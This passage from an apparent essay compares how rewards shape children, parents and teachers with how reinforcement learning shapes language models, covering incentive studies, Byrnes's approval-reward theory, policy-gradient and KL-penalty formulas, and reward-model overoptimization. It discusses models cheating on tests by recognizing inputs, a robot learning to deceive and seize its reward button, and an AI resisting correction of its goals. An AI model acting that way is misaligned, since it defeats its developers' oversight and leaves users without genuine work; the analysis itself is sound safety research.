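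Rewards can also give people an outside reason for what they do. *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (Lepper, Greene and Nisbett, 1973) studied preschoolers who already liked drawing with felt-tip markers. Some drew after being promised a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon, others received the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and the rest drew and got nothing.

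One to two weeks later, the markers were back in the classroom and nobody mentioned certificates. Children who had expected a certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 18% for those who had received one as a surprise and 17% for those who had received none. Since the surprise certificate didn't reduce drawing, the reduction in the first group seems to have come from drawing *in order to* get the certificate.

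Psychologists call the wish to do something for its own sake intrinsic motivation, and they usually measure it by how much of an activity people choose to do once the rewards have stopped. This is a better measure of motives than behavior under reward, but it is still indirect. A child who draws less may enjoy drawing less than before or may be waiting for another offer of a reward.

### Which rewards reduce interest

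Researchers then argued for years about how general this effect is. According to Deci, Koestner and Ryan, the question became especially pressing for schools in 1994, when Cameron and Pierce pooled the existing experiments, concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation, and told teachers they had no reason to resist incentive systems. Deci and colleagues responded in 1999 with their own meta-analysis of 128 experiments. The figures below compare what rewarded and unrewarded people chose to do afterward, in standard deviations. A figure of −0.40 means that the rewarded group scored 0.40 standard deviations below the unrewarded one.

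| Reward | Effect on later free-choice behavior |
|---|---|
| Praise and other positive feedback | +0.33 |
| Unexpected tangible reward | about zero |
| Tangible reward that did not depend on doing the task | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Expected reward for working on the task | −0.40 |
| Expected reward for completing it | −0.36 |
| Expected reward for doing it well | −0.28 |

Deci and colleagues explain the pattern with cognitive evaluation theory. People can take a reward as a sign that they are good at something, which raises their interest, or feel controlled by it, which lowers their interest. Praise mostly raises interest, although praise that sounds like pressure can lower it. Payment for good performance works in both ways, which may be why its average effect is a little smaller. But when people received less than the full payment because they had not done well enough, the effect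 was about −0.88. Of these conditions, this one is the most similar to a grader that gives most attempts a low score.

Cameron's side replied in the same year with *Effects of reward on intrinsic motivation* (Eisenberger et al., 1999), which concluded that a reward's effect on motivation depends on what people must do to earn it. Rewards for meeting vague standards made people less likely to choose the task later. Rewards for meeting a definite standard did not affect that choice but increased the interest people reported, and rewards for outdoing others increased both later choice of the task and reported interest. On this account, paying people just for turning up suggests that the task is trivial, while paying for excellence suggests that it matters. Eisenberger et al. also found that rewards increased people's sense of self-determination, contrary to the idea that rewards feel controlling.

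In *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, Deci and colleagues objected that this last finding confuses two things, since a person can feel able to control whether a reward arrives and still feel that the reward is causing their behavior. The only new finding they accepted as reliable, based on six studies, was that people who expected to be evaluated against high standards were less motivated afterward if they got no reward than if they got one.

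The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Neither found that unexpected rewards or ordinary praise reduce interest much, and both found that some expected rewards make people less likely to return to something they enjoyed. Both accept that rewards do not undermine interest in dull tasks, presumably because there is little interest to lose. In a later meta-analysis, Cameron and her colleagues found that rewards could increase interest in such tasks. The timing of a reward may matter too. *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* describes experiments by Woolley and colleagues in which an immediate bonus raised people's interest in a task more than a delayed one.

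*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that nearly all these studies used simple activities such as puzzles and drawing, and that Lepper and his colleagues chose the half of the nursery school children who liked drawing most. Keeping a promise differs from these pastimes because people often think they should do it even when they don't enjoy it.

One experiment tested something closer to a value. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016), 96 three-year-olds divided things fairly with a partner and received a material reward, praise or a neutral response. The children then had further chances to even out an unfair division by giving up some of their own share. Those who had received material rewards were less willing to do so than the others. The experiment covers only a short period, but it suggests that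 material rewards can weaken willingness to share fairly as well as interest in hobbies.

These findings don't show that reward would weaken a language model's character in the same way. The children who drew less had known about the certificate beforehand, and its effect apparently depended on what they took it to mean. A training update can change a model even if the model has no information about a grader. An ordinary training reward is in this respect most like the surprise certificate, except that it does change the model's behavior, while the surprise certificate had no measurable effect on the children's later drawing.

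### The day-care fine

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, tested the question outside the laboratory, at ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The other four did not introduce a fine.

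Lateness roughly doubled over the next few weeks in the centers with the fine, with no such rise in the other centers. The centers dropped the fine at the start of the 17th week, but parents kept coming late at the higher rate.

The most popular explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. Once they thought of it that way, removing the fine did not bring back the guilt.

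But Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that requires no change in values. Parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the center would expel their child. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was small, and they still knew this after the fine ended. The study recorded only when parents arrived, so it can't show whether they felt less guilty or less afraid.

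The fine was also too small to show what strong pressure does. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the same two economists tested payments of different sizes. They gave 160 students 50 questions from an IQ test and paid some of them for each correct answer.

| Payment per correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

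Students performed worse with a tiny payment than with none, and better with a larger one, but tripling the larger payment did not improve their performance further. Here, stronger pressure overcame whatever harm the weak payment had done to performance. Nobody tested whether the well-paid students would have answered further questions for free, so the results only describe behavior.

### Teachers who changed the answers

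Strong incentives are riskier when people can raise the measured result without doing the work. In 1996, the Chicago public schools began putting elementary schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and holding back low-scoring pupils in certain grades. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt searched the city's test results from 1993 to 2000 for signs that teachers or administrators had altered pupils' answers.

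They looked for two signs in the same classroom. One was a jump in scores that vanished the following year, since pupils who have really learned something should keep most of the gain. The other was an odd pattern in the answer sheets. Pupils might get hard questions right and easy ones wrong, or many of them might give the same run of answers, as could happen if a teacher in a hurry filled in the same few answers on one sheet after another.

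Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating happened in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, a minimum because their method misses careful cheats. Cheating became more common in low-scoring classrooms when the stakes rose. The school system later retested more than a hundred classrooms under tighter supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms that Jacob and Levitt had flagged, while pupils of teachers with honest gains largely kept those gains.

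Researchers have since seen language models learn to cheat on tests during training. The Chicago study shows that people, including teachers, also cheat when the stakes rise. It found no sign of cheating in most classrooms, even though the tests were the same across the city.

The answer sheets show what the teachers did but not what they thought about it. A teacher who changed answers in 1997 may have cared about honesty as much as before and felt terrible, or may never have cared about it. Some may have reasoned that the tests were unfair to poor children, so changing a few answers did no real harm.

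### Measured and unmeasured work

Even a teacher who never cheats may neglect part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed a model of what happens when an employer can measure only some of an employee's work. Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours a day preparing pupils for a test and t₂ hours encouraging curiosity, which nobody measures. The school pays a bonus of *b* for each hour's worth of test results. A simple version of the teacher's overall benefit is:

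U = *b*t₁ + 6(t₁ + t₂) − ½t₁² − ½t₂² − ½t₁t₂

The second term says that the teacher values both kinds of work, at 6 an hour, and would do some of each without a bonus. The next two terms make each kind of work more tiring as the hours add up. The last term connects them, because an hour on one makes an hour on the other harder. The teacher picks the hours that make U as large as possible, which gives:

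t₁ = 4 + 4*b*/3

t₂ = 4 − 2*b*/3

With no bonus, the teacher spends four hours on test preparation and four on encouraging curiosity. With a bonus of 3, the teacher spends eight hours on test preparation and two on encouraging curiosity. With a bonus of 6, all twelve hours go to test preparation. Total hours rise, so a school that looked only at effort or test scores would think the bonus was working. If the unmeasured work is important enough, Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis favors a weak bonus or a flat salary, even though the school could easily afford a strong bonus.

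Effort shifts away from curiosity because the school gives a bonus for reading but no reward for curiosity. A noisy test makes the problem worse only indirectly, and even a perfectly accurate reading test would still cause it. Rewarding both tasks would help, but the school would need a way to measure curiosity.

The teacher's values never change in this calculation. The 6 stays in the formula, so if the school abolishes the bonus, the teacher goes back to four hours of each. In the day-care centers, by contrast, the old behavior did not return, and the children kept drawing less after the certificates stopped.

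A teacher's bonus differs from a weight update because it exists outside the teacher's head, and the teacher can stop responding when it ends. Reinforcement learning has no separate bonus to take away, because training builds the response to reward into the weights that produce all of the model's behavior. A model that has learned in training to put all its effort into passing tests will tend to keep doing so for users who run no tests. In the formula, this is like permanently adding the bonus to the value the teacher places on test preparation. The model may still behave differently in situations where nothing resembles a test.

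### Coercive persuasion

No ethics board would approve an experiment that put severe pressure on adults, but something like one has happened in wartime. During the Korean War, Chinese forces tried to convert captured American soldiers to communism. Edgar Schein, then a US Army psychologist, interviewed many of them as they came home in 1953 and described the program in *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956).

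The camp authorities separated officers from enlisted men, planted informers and held back letters from home, so that prisoners had few people to trust. They lectured for hours and then made the men discuss the lectures in groups. They began with trivial requests, such as copying out a mild statement, and worked up to confessions and broadcasts. They gave cooperative prisoners better food, medicine or more freedom, in camps where many men had died of hunger and disease.

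The program was much better at changing what prisoners did than what they believed. Many cooperated in small ways, and the Army later estimated that about 15% of the men who returned had seriously collaborated. But Schein found few who had become convinced communists. Of the more than 4,000 American prisoners who survived, 21 refused to go home at the end of the war, and most of those 21 eventually left China.

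Civilians held in prisons in mainland China seem to have changed more than the soldiers in the camps. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) describes such cases. The authorities put each new prisoner in a cell with others who were further along in their "reform" and pressed the newcomer day and night to confess. Soldiers in the camps could make fun of a lecture among friends, but a prisoner in one of these cells had nobody to joke with. Some civilians came out insisting that they had been guilty of spying and that their captors had treated them justly.

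In most cases, these beliefs faded after the prisoners had been home for a while. Schein thought that a new belief lasts only if it fits the person's personality and the people around them support it. The fading makes coercive persuasion look weak over the long term, but the interviews were biased, because soldiers talking to an Army psychologist when collaborators might face a court-martial had good reason to play down any sympathy for communism. Schein also had no comparable group of prisoners who had faced only gentle persuasion.

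The guards, like a grader, could reward only what they saw and heard, so a prisoner could recite a lecture for an extra meal without believing it. He also had a lifetime of memories from before the camp, and eventually went back to people who shared his old views. But training alters the same weights that hold a model's earlier character, and the change lasts unless the developer restores an earlier copy or trains the model back to its old character.

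## Arguments about whether gentleness is what makes socialization work

The American prisoners in Korea mostly kept their old beliefs under severe pressure, while most children adopt many of their parents' values under much milder pressure. This difference could mean that people come to care about norms because the pressure is gentle. If so, heavy outcome-based reinforcement learning would be a poor way to give a model values or preserve the ones it has. But children might care about norms for another reason, such as an inborn wish for approval. In that case, gentler training would do little for a model that lacked this wish.

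### Adding norms to existing motives

On one view, weak social pressure works because it adds a scruple to a child's existing motives without removing them. A child who learns to share, for example, still wants the toy. Reinforcement learning that scores every attempt could instead gradually remove any motive that doesn't help the score.

People keep desires that their upbringing discourages. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's social instincts, points out in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it. He was responding to an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who think a trained model is unlikely to keep such a desire. They argue that if a model were secretly planning to kill someone, training would dismantle the circuits behind the plan and reuse them to get a better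 score.

Byrnes guesses that the brain revises desires in a cruder way, through temporal difference learning. Something becomes more appealing when it turns out better than expected and less appealing when it turns out worse. This process presumably does little to change a desire that a person never acts on.

Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, also doubts that training would remove the murderous plan. He argues that training improves a model's ability to score well, whatever its ultimate goal. A model with a strange goal might pursue a high score as a means to that goal, and training would then put no pressure on the goal itself. The same reasoning suggests that the pressure on a motive depends on whether the motive lowers the score, so an honest character could survive a great deal of training on tasks where honesty doesn't lower it.

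Preserving a child's motives is also good only if those motives are good. Samin notes that children are already disposed to want things like chocolate and cooperation, so parents do not have to specify everything they value. He asks the reader to imagine an alien child who finds goodness in sorting pebbles. Rewards might teach this child to speak English, but it could still want to sort pebbles. A gentle upbringing would preserve the alien's motives just as well as a human child's. So gentleness may explain why upbringing does little damage, but not why children start to care about norms.

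### An inborn wish for approval

Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, attributes much of this caring to an innate drive he calls approval reward. He thinks of the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function that scores pain as bad, eating when hungry as good, and dozens of other things as good or bad. His earlier *Neuroscience of human social instincts* places these innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He says the learning happens in areas such as the cortex, which start out more or less random.

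Approval reward acts most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. If Zoe seems pleased while talking to you, you feel good, and if she seems displeased, you feel bad. You therefore come to want Zoe to like you and what you are doing. The reaction spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and you only imagine what she would think. Because imagined approval feels good immediately, people can reward themselves for following a norm when nobody is watching. Byrnes suspects that this happens thousands of times a day.

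Byrnes gives the example of someone saving money to buy a car in three months. He thinks the saver usually enjoys saving, even though it looks like putting up with something unpleasant now for a reward later. In his view, the enjoyment comes from feeling proud of the plan and telling friends about it, or at least imagining doing so.

If Byrnes is right, parents can apply only light pressure because children mostly reward themselves. In Dahl's study, objections to hurting others were fairly rare, but even these may be enough to show children what people they look up to dislike. Children can then imagine that disapproval the rest of the time.

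Approval reward would also affect which desires people endorse in themselves. Byrnes argues that people mostly want to have the desires their friends and idols would admire. Someone who wants candy may wish they didn't, and someone who hates homework may wish they liked it. Admired people can also approve of growing up and changing one's mind, so people are often content for their values to change.

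The findings of *Cross cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride* fit this account. The study tested 2,085 people in 16 countries on 25 acts and traits. The pride people felt about an act or trait closely tracked how much others valued it, with an average correlation of 0.82 for audiences in the same country and 0.75 for foreign ones. Other positive emotions that occur along with pride did not show this relationship. But the correlations don't show that pride makes people follow norms, and they provide little evidence about what happens in the brain. Byrnes describes the brain circuit as hypothetical.

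Philosophers and psychologists have also proposed that people have a dedicated system for norms. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes it as a set of mechanisms for learning the rules of one's community, following them and punishing people who break them. On this view, a person might follow a rule just because it is a rule, without imagining that anyone would admire them for it. The two theories differ about human motives, but both imply that an AI without these mechanisms might not respond to upbringing as a child does.

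The forbidden-toy experiments are harder to explain by approval reward alone. In Freedman's study, boys who had heard a severe threat were more likely to play with the robot weeks later than boys who had heard a mild one, even though the severe threat included much more disapproval. Byrnes's theory can accommodate this, because he thinks people care much less about the disapproval of someone they regard as an enemy, and a child may briefly see a furious adult that way. Gentleness would then matter because it keeps the child caring what the adult thinks, and it would achieve little in a child who had never cared.

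### A learner without the drive

Byrnes imagines an engineer who secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to develop a desire to be *noticed* following the rules and to be quite willing to deceive, rather than to take pride in following them as one might hope. The engineer presses the button for what they see, so breaking a rule unseen doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

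If the robot could see the button, the result might be worse. It could learn to want the button pressed, and eventually seize it.

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world. Approval reward also depends on what the person is thinking. A child who imagines her grandmother's disappointment feels bad even if her grandmother never finds out. An ordinary test suite is behaviorist because it gives a program the same score regardless of what the model was thinking while writing it.

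Byrnes's robot would also view its own desires differently than a person does. If it wanted to cure cancer, it would want to keep wanting to, because losing the desire would make a cure less likely. It would have no friends it admired, whose opinions might make it welcome a change in what it wanted. It might therefore resist developers who later tried to correct its goals, even gently.

People with sociopathic traits are the nearest human comparison. Byrnes thinks many of them have unusually weak approval reward and weak sympathy. Many presumably received ordinary praise and scolding as children, which suggests that a normal upbringing does not make everyone care about norms. But in Kochanska's research, the children who seemed to benefit from a mutually responsive relationship with their mothers were the more callous and unemotional ones. If approval moves these children less, something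 else in the relationship may be helping them. Or they may have a weak drive for approval that needs a warmer relationship to work.

Approval reward isn't foolproof in people, either. One commenter on Byrnes's article reported deliberately replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional character. They then began to feel proud of selfish acts, a feeling they had almost never had before. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that people can get around their internal judge by replacing it. Byrnes says he has strong concerns about whether approval reward would work in a powerful AI.

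### Whether pretraining can stand in for the drive

Byrnes thinks today's language models behave to some extent as if they had a drive for approval, even though they have no hypothalamus and their developers have not written approval reward into them. He credits imitation, since the models have learned from an enormous amount of text by people who do want approval. Pessimists reply that the behavior is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Asked who is right, Byrnes answers "Beats me", partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to the kind of AI that worries him most.

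Byrnes explains in his reply to Belrose and Pope that a person copies somebody because they want to, whereas a pretrained model outputs what it predicts, without needing any desire to imitate. A model can therefore write as a proud, scrupulous person would without having a separate source of pride. Whether this matters depends on whether the imitation is deep enough to guide the model in unfamiliar situations.

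A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an article by Byrnes, thought that Anthropic's model Claude Opus could already reason carefully about unusual cases, using moral intuitions from its pretraining and from training on its constitution. The commenter argued that people also learn much of their morality from culture. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw little wrong with it, so their instincts evidently did not produce concern for everyone. Writing and argument helped to extend that concern, and a model learns from both. The commenter would rather have a being with Claude's morality rule the world than a randomly chosen human.

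Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that moral movements succeed by appealing to feelings people already have. Compassion has inspired many such movements, but nobody has started one about something people have no feelings about, such as whether trees have an even or odd number of leaves.

This is a reasonable point about how people acquire morality, but a model can learn from a culture's books without wanting to absorb the culture. It is less clear what would keep the morality in place. A person's wish for approval keeps producing rewards throughout life, including while they are learning a competitive job, whereas pretraining ends before most reinforcement learning begins. If the later rewards push a model away from its human-like character, nothing equivalent to pride automatically counteracts them, so the developer has to correct the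 model.

Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to grow more influential, which would dilute the effect of imitation. He also expects competition to favor determined, rule-bending systems, because an AI working alone has to withstand people trying to manipulate it.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes contrasts two sources of AI ability. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A system can do impressive things by imitating skilled humans, who are mostly not ruthless, or by searching for whatever actions bring about a result. Byrnes thinks such a search leads to ruthlessness unless the designers find a way to prevent it. Under that kind of search, he argues, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying." He claims that language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, and that going far beyond human knowledge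 would require search.

Commenters questioned both parts of this claim. One noted that developers were using more and more reinforcement learning, which makes it less certain that imitation explains what models can do. The commenter also suggested that a model built on imitation might pursue results and still have human-like goals, just as most people plan and invent things without becoming ruthless.

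Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. Suppose someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opens it after the equivalent of thousands of years. For the models to have built up new sciences, something must have selected which new ideas to keep, or errors would have piled up. He argues that this selection would have to depend on results, and that over the centuries it would dilute what the models had learned from people. The commenter asked why models could not also imitate how humans invent things, social instincts included.

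The box example shows why a good starting character might not be enough if later learning never refers back to it, but it does not show that the character must disappear. An idea about chemistry can survive because it works, without any pressure on the model to lie about it. Developers also rarely leave a model alone for thousands of years, since they can keep mixing in human text or character training.

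### Sculpting desires too much or too little

In an article on sculpting, Byrnes asks how closely training should fit a learner's desires to its rewards. The article is about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI that would keep learning as people do, and not about language models. Such an AI would learn in two ways, by changing what it knows and by changing what it wants. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives you new knowledge but leaves your desires the same, while trying an activity and enjoying it may make you want to do it again.

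A simplified version of the temporal difference rule for desires is:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The value is how appealing the AI finds an action, and the learning rate, α, is how much each experience changes that value. Suppose the AI starts with a distaste for lying, with a value of −1, and every lie nobody notices earns a reward of +1. If α is 0.1, the first such lie raises the value to −0.8. After seven, the value is slightly above zero, and the AI finds lying appealing.

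If α is 0.05, the same change takes 14 lies, so gentler updates delay it but don't prevent it. Catching the AI more often would help more, because the value would tend to settle below zero if people noticed more than half its lies and each of those earned −1. In this simple example, inconsistent feedback makes the problem worse, as it seemed to do in the families of the aggressive boys.

Byrnes calls the first danger over-sculpting. The longer the updates continue, the better the AI's desires fit the reward function, including the function's mistakes. If it rewards positive human feedback, a sufficiently capable AI might kidnap people's families to get that feedback.

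The obvious remedy is to stop changing the desires early, by setting α to zero. This would work if the AI learned the intended desire before the loophole, but Byrnes doubts that it would. "Don't mislead people" does not seem simpler to learn than "don't get caught misleading people", and he expects the AI to learn not to get caught first because that is more directly connected to people getting annoyed. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, has described a more hopeful possibility, that human values are simpler to learn than the details of how people collect feedback. Nobody can settle this by argument alone, because what counts as simple depends on the learner.

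Stopping early also creates the opposite danger, under-sculpting. The AI's desires may depend on accidents of early learning and apply badly to new situations. Suppose it wants to help people and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith, which would help him in one sense but not in another. A person could think about the case from several angles and keep checking how each possibility felt. Byrnes worries that an AI would have no such feelings to check and might end up with an almost random preference, or do nothing.

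The commenter who praised Claude's moral reasoning doubted this too, because a model might consult the intuitions it had learned from text. Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about part of the problem wrongly. Another commenter objected to the idea of a scale with a safe point in the middle, because an AI could have both problems at once.

People may partly escape the dilemma because their brains limit when certain desires can change. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being who offers his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporizes a distant planet of peaceful aliens. He says he would refuse, even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant. In his account, part of the brain learns to recognize other people's feelings when they are physically present. When nobody is there, its learning rate drops to zero, but it still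 produces the reaction. Wronging a friend without getting caught therefore doesn't teach most people to stop caring about the friend. Byrnes compares this to a fear of spiders, which can last through thousands of harmless encounters.

If he is right, human values are stable partly because of restrictions on when desires can change, and how gently parents apply pressure matters less. But one commenter thought that at least a few percent of people would keep pressing the button, and that most people behave well largely because they depend on others and expect to get caught if they don't. Byrnes mostly agreed. He had meant to show that such compassion is possible, without claiming that it governs everyone.

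The dilemma applies only loosely to language models. Byrnes acknowledges that the line between desires and behavior is fuzzy in their reinforcement learning. An update that makes a model better at coding can also change its character, so a developer cannot simply set α to zero for character and keep it above zero for coding.

### Tools that no parent has

Belrose and Pope consider the weakness of parental pressure a handicap. In "AI is easy to control" (2023), they point out that parents can't adjust a child's brain directly and have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments, which they call "crude and error-prone tools." Yet most people absorb the values of their culture fairly well.

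Belrose and Pope argue that if crude tools work on children, the more precise tools available to AI developers should work better on models. Developers can inspect and change every weight in a model and choose all of its training data. They can also repeat an experiment from the same starting point, because the model retains nothing from the last attempt. Belrose and Pope add that human values can't be very complicated, since children learn them within a few years.

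Byrnes thinks this gives parents too much credit. He finds talk of parents shaping children into kind adults almost as absurd as talk of parents shaping them into adults with four-chambered hearts. In his view, evolution supplied the drives that make children want to fit in, and a developer with better tools than a parent would still not have those drives to work with.

The comparison with hearts goes too far. People in every culture have four-chambered hearts, but what they admire varies a good deal, and on Byrnes's own theory children take their norms from the people around them. He accepts elsewhere that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who had lived among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would probably have had quite different goals. People clearly get much of the content of their values from their upbringing, even if evolution gives them the wish to have values.

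Developers can also have access to a model's weights without understanding them. Soares, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, calls this access a reason for hope but says that slow progress in working out what goes on inside models undermines that hope. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the weights precisely, but the grader's scores determine which adjustments it makes. The developer doesn't identify the weights responsible for honesty and protect them.

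Precise control therefore helps only if the reward matches what the developer intended. In the median task, even a perfectly precise update would reinforce both the repair and the trick with the test inputs. A developer who could control every weight would still need to notice the trick.

Samin makes a similar objection about values. He agrees that a capable AI would easily learn what people want, but he doesn't think knowing it would make the AI care. Someone still has to specify a training target that is safe to pursue with great skill, and then get an AI to pursue that target rather than something that merely coincided with it in training. Parents can get by with vague instructions because their children already want similar things and are unlikely to find extraordinary ways of earning praise.

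These objections are weaker against the argument that developers can repeat experiments. If developers discover that a model has learned to recognize test inputs, they can change the tests, go back to an earlier copy of the model and train it again, whereas parents can't raise the same child again. Samin doubts that this would work on a superhuman AI that could tell a simulation from the real world and behave well only in the simulation. With less capable models, developers can correct a badly written reward by retraining, provided they find the mistake.

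## Measures of optimization strength in reinforcement learning

Optimization strength is how far and how reliably a process moves behavior toward what it rewards. Developers need to know how far training has moved a model before they can decide whether to return to an earlier copy, and anyone who claims that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a model than parents put on a child needs a way to measure that pressure. The mathematics shows how a rare cheat can come to dominate a model's behavior, but measurements of trained models suggest that reinforcement learning often changes them less than its reputation implies.

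### The policy-gradient update

Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods. A policy is the set of probabilities a model gives to its possible responses, and the gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the average score. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

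∇J = average over attempts of Σₜ R(y) × ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the task, *y* is an attempt made up of tokens yₜ, and R(y) is its score. The last term is the change in the weights that would most quickly make a given token more likely. The algorithm multiplies this change by the score, adds up the results and moves the weights a small step in the direction of the total.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm in the median example, replaces each attempt's raw score with a comparison to the rest of its group. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training with groups of 16 attempts. If only one attempt passes, it gets +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If 15 pass, each of them gets only +0.26. The same correct answer can therefore be reinforced 15 times as strongly when success is rare.

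The update works only on attempts the model makes, so if the model never cheats during training, no update directly reinforces cheating. The probability of cheating can still change, because all responses depend on the same weights, which is how training on archaic bird names could affect answers about other things. A behavior with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt has about a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16. In a long run, even much rarer behaviors can appear and be reinforced. One with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would appear about five times in five million attempts.

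Training doesn't consistently encourage or discourage a trait that is unrelated to the score. Suppose the model puts a joke in the comments of half its programs, and the jokes don't affect whether the programs pass. Passing and failing attempts then contain jokes equally often, so the pushes for and against joking cancel out on average. Morris and colleagues describe this as separating signal from noise. Features that go with reward accumulate as the model makes new attempts.

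But a trait can affect the score without anyone intending it. If the model sometimes stops and admits that it can't repair the function, those attempts fail, and the updates make such honest admissions rarer.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving the model away from its starting point. The algorithm then tries to maximize:

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

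KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, and the sum runs over all possible responses. The KL divergence is zero if each response has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. β sets how much reward is subtracted for a given amount of divergence.

Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy under this objective is:

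π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The starting model acts as a prior and the reward as evidence, much as in the formula for persona selection. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula for the optimum whether the reward comes from human preferences or automatic checks of correctness.

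Suppose a model cheats on a task 1% of the time and works honestly 99% of the time, and cheating earns a reward of 1 while honest work earns 0. With β = 1, the weight on cheating becomes 0.01 × e, or about 0.027, and the weight on honest work stays at 0.99. Dividing by their sum gives cheating a probability of about 2.7%. With β = 0.1, the weight on cheating becomes 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 220, and the model almost always cheats.

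| β | Multiplier for cheating | Cheating at the optimum | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

The formula also covers the two special cases from the update rule. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative odds.

In practice, β is a poor guide to how strong a training run was, and the divergence the model reaches is a more useful measure. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, which would make the multiplier in this example a 435-digit number, and also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. With a penalty that weak, the length of the run and the size of its steps probably limited how far the model moved more than the penalty did. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly argues that explicit KL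 penalties often achieve little more than stopping training once the divergence reaches some threshold.

Some developers use no penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that for pass-or-fail rewards, under certain conditions, a policy gradient without a penalty still ends up at the fully successful policy closest to the starting model. That policy is the starting model with its failing responses removed and the probabilities of the rest rescaled. A model that starts out repairing the median function in 20% of attempts, using the trick with the test inputs in 1% and failing in the other 79% would end up repairing the function about 95% of the time and cheating about 5% of the time. But if it could never manage the repair, it would end up cheating every time. So a shortcut should spread furthest on tasks that the model can't do honestly.

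### Over-optimized reward models

In these examples the reward is simply given, but a grader may score the wrong thing. Early work on this problem focused on reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a developer optimizes hard against one. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models, called proxies, on its labels. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

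At first the gold score rose along with the proxy's, but past a certain point it fell. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the curve as:

R(d) = d × (a − b ln d), where d = √KL

The constants *a* and *b* depend on factors such as the size of the reward model and how much data it was trained on. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to its starting value at about 148. In this setting, optimizing against the same grader raises the true reward at first but eventually pushes it below where it started.

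Rafailov and colleagues found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. They measured quality by GPT-4's judgments of the answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work did not find a clear law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve.

Developers have also changed what they optimize. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek checked answers with fixed rules instead of learned reward models, because it had seen models hack learned rewards during large-scale training. It used preference-based rewards for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. Fixed rules avoid the errors of a learned grader, but they can still have gaps. For example, a model can pass some tests by recognizing their inputs.

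### Five components of pressure

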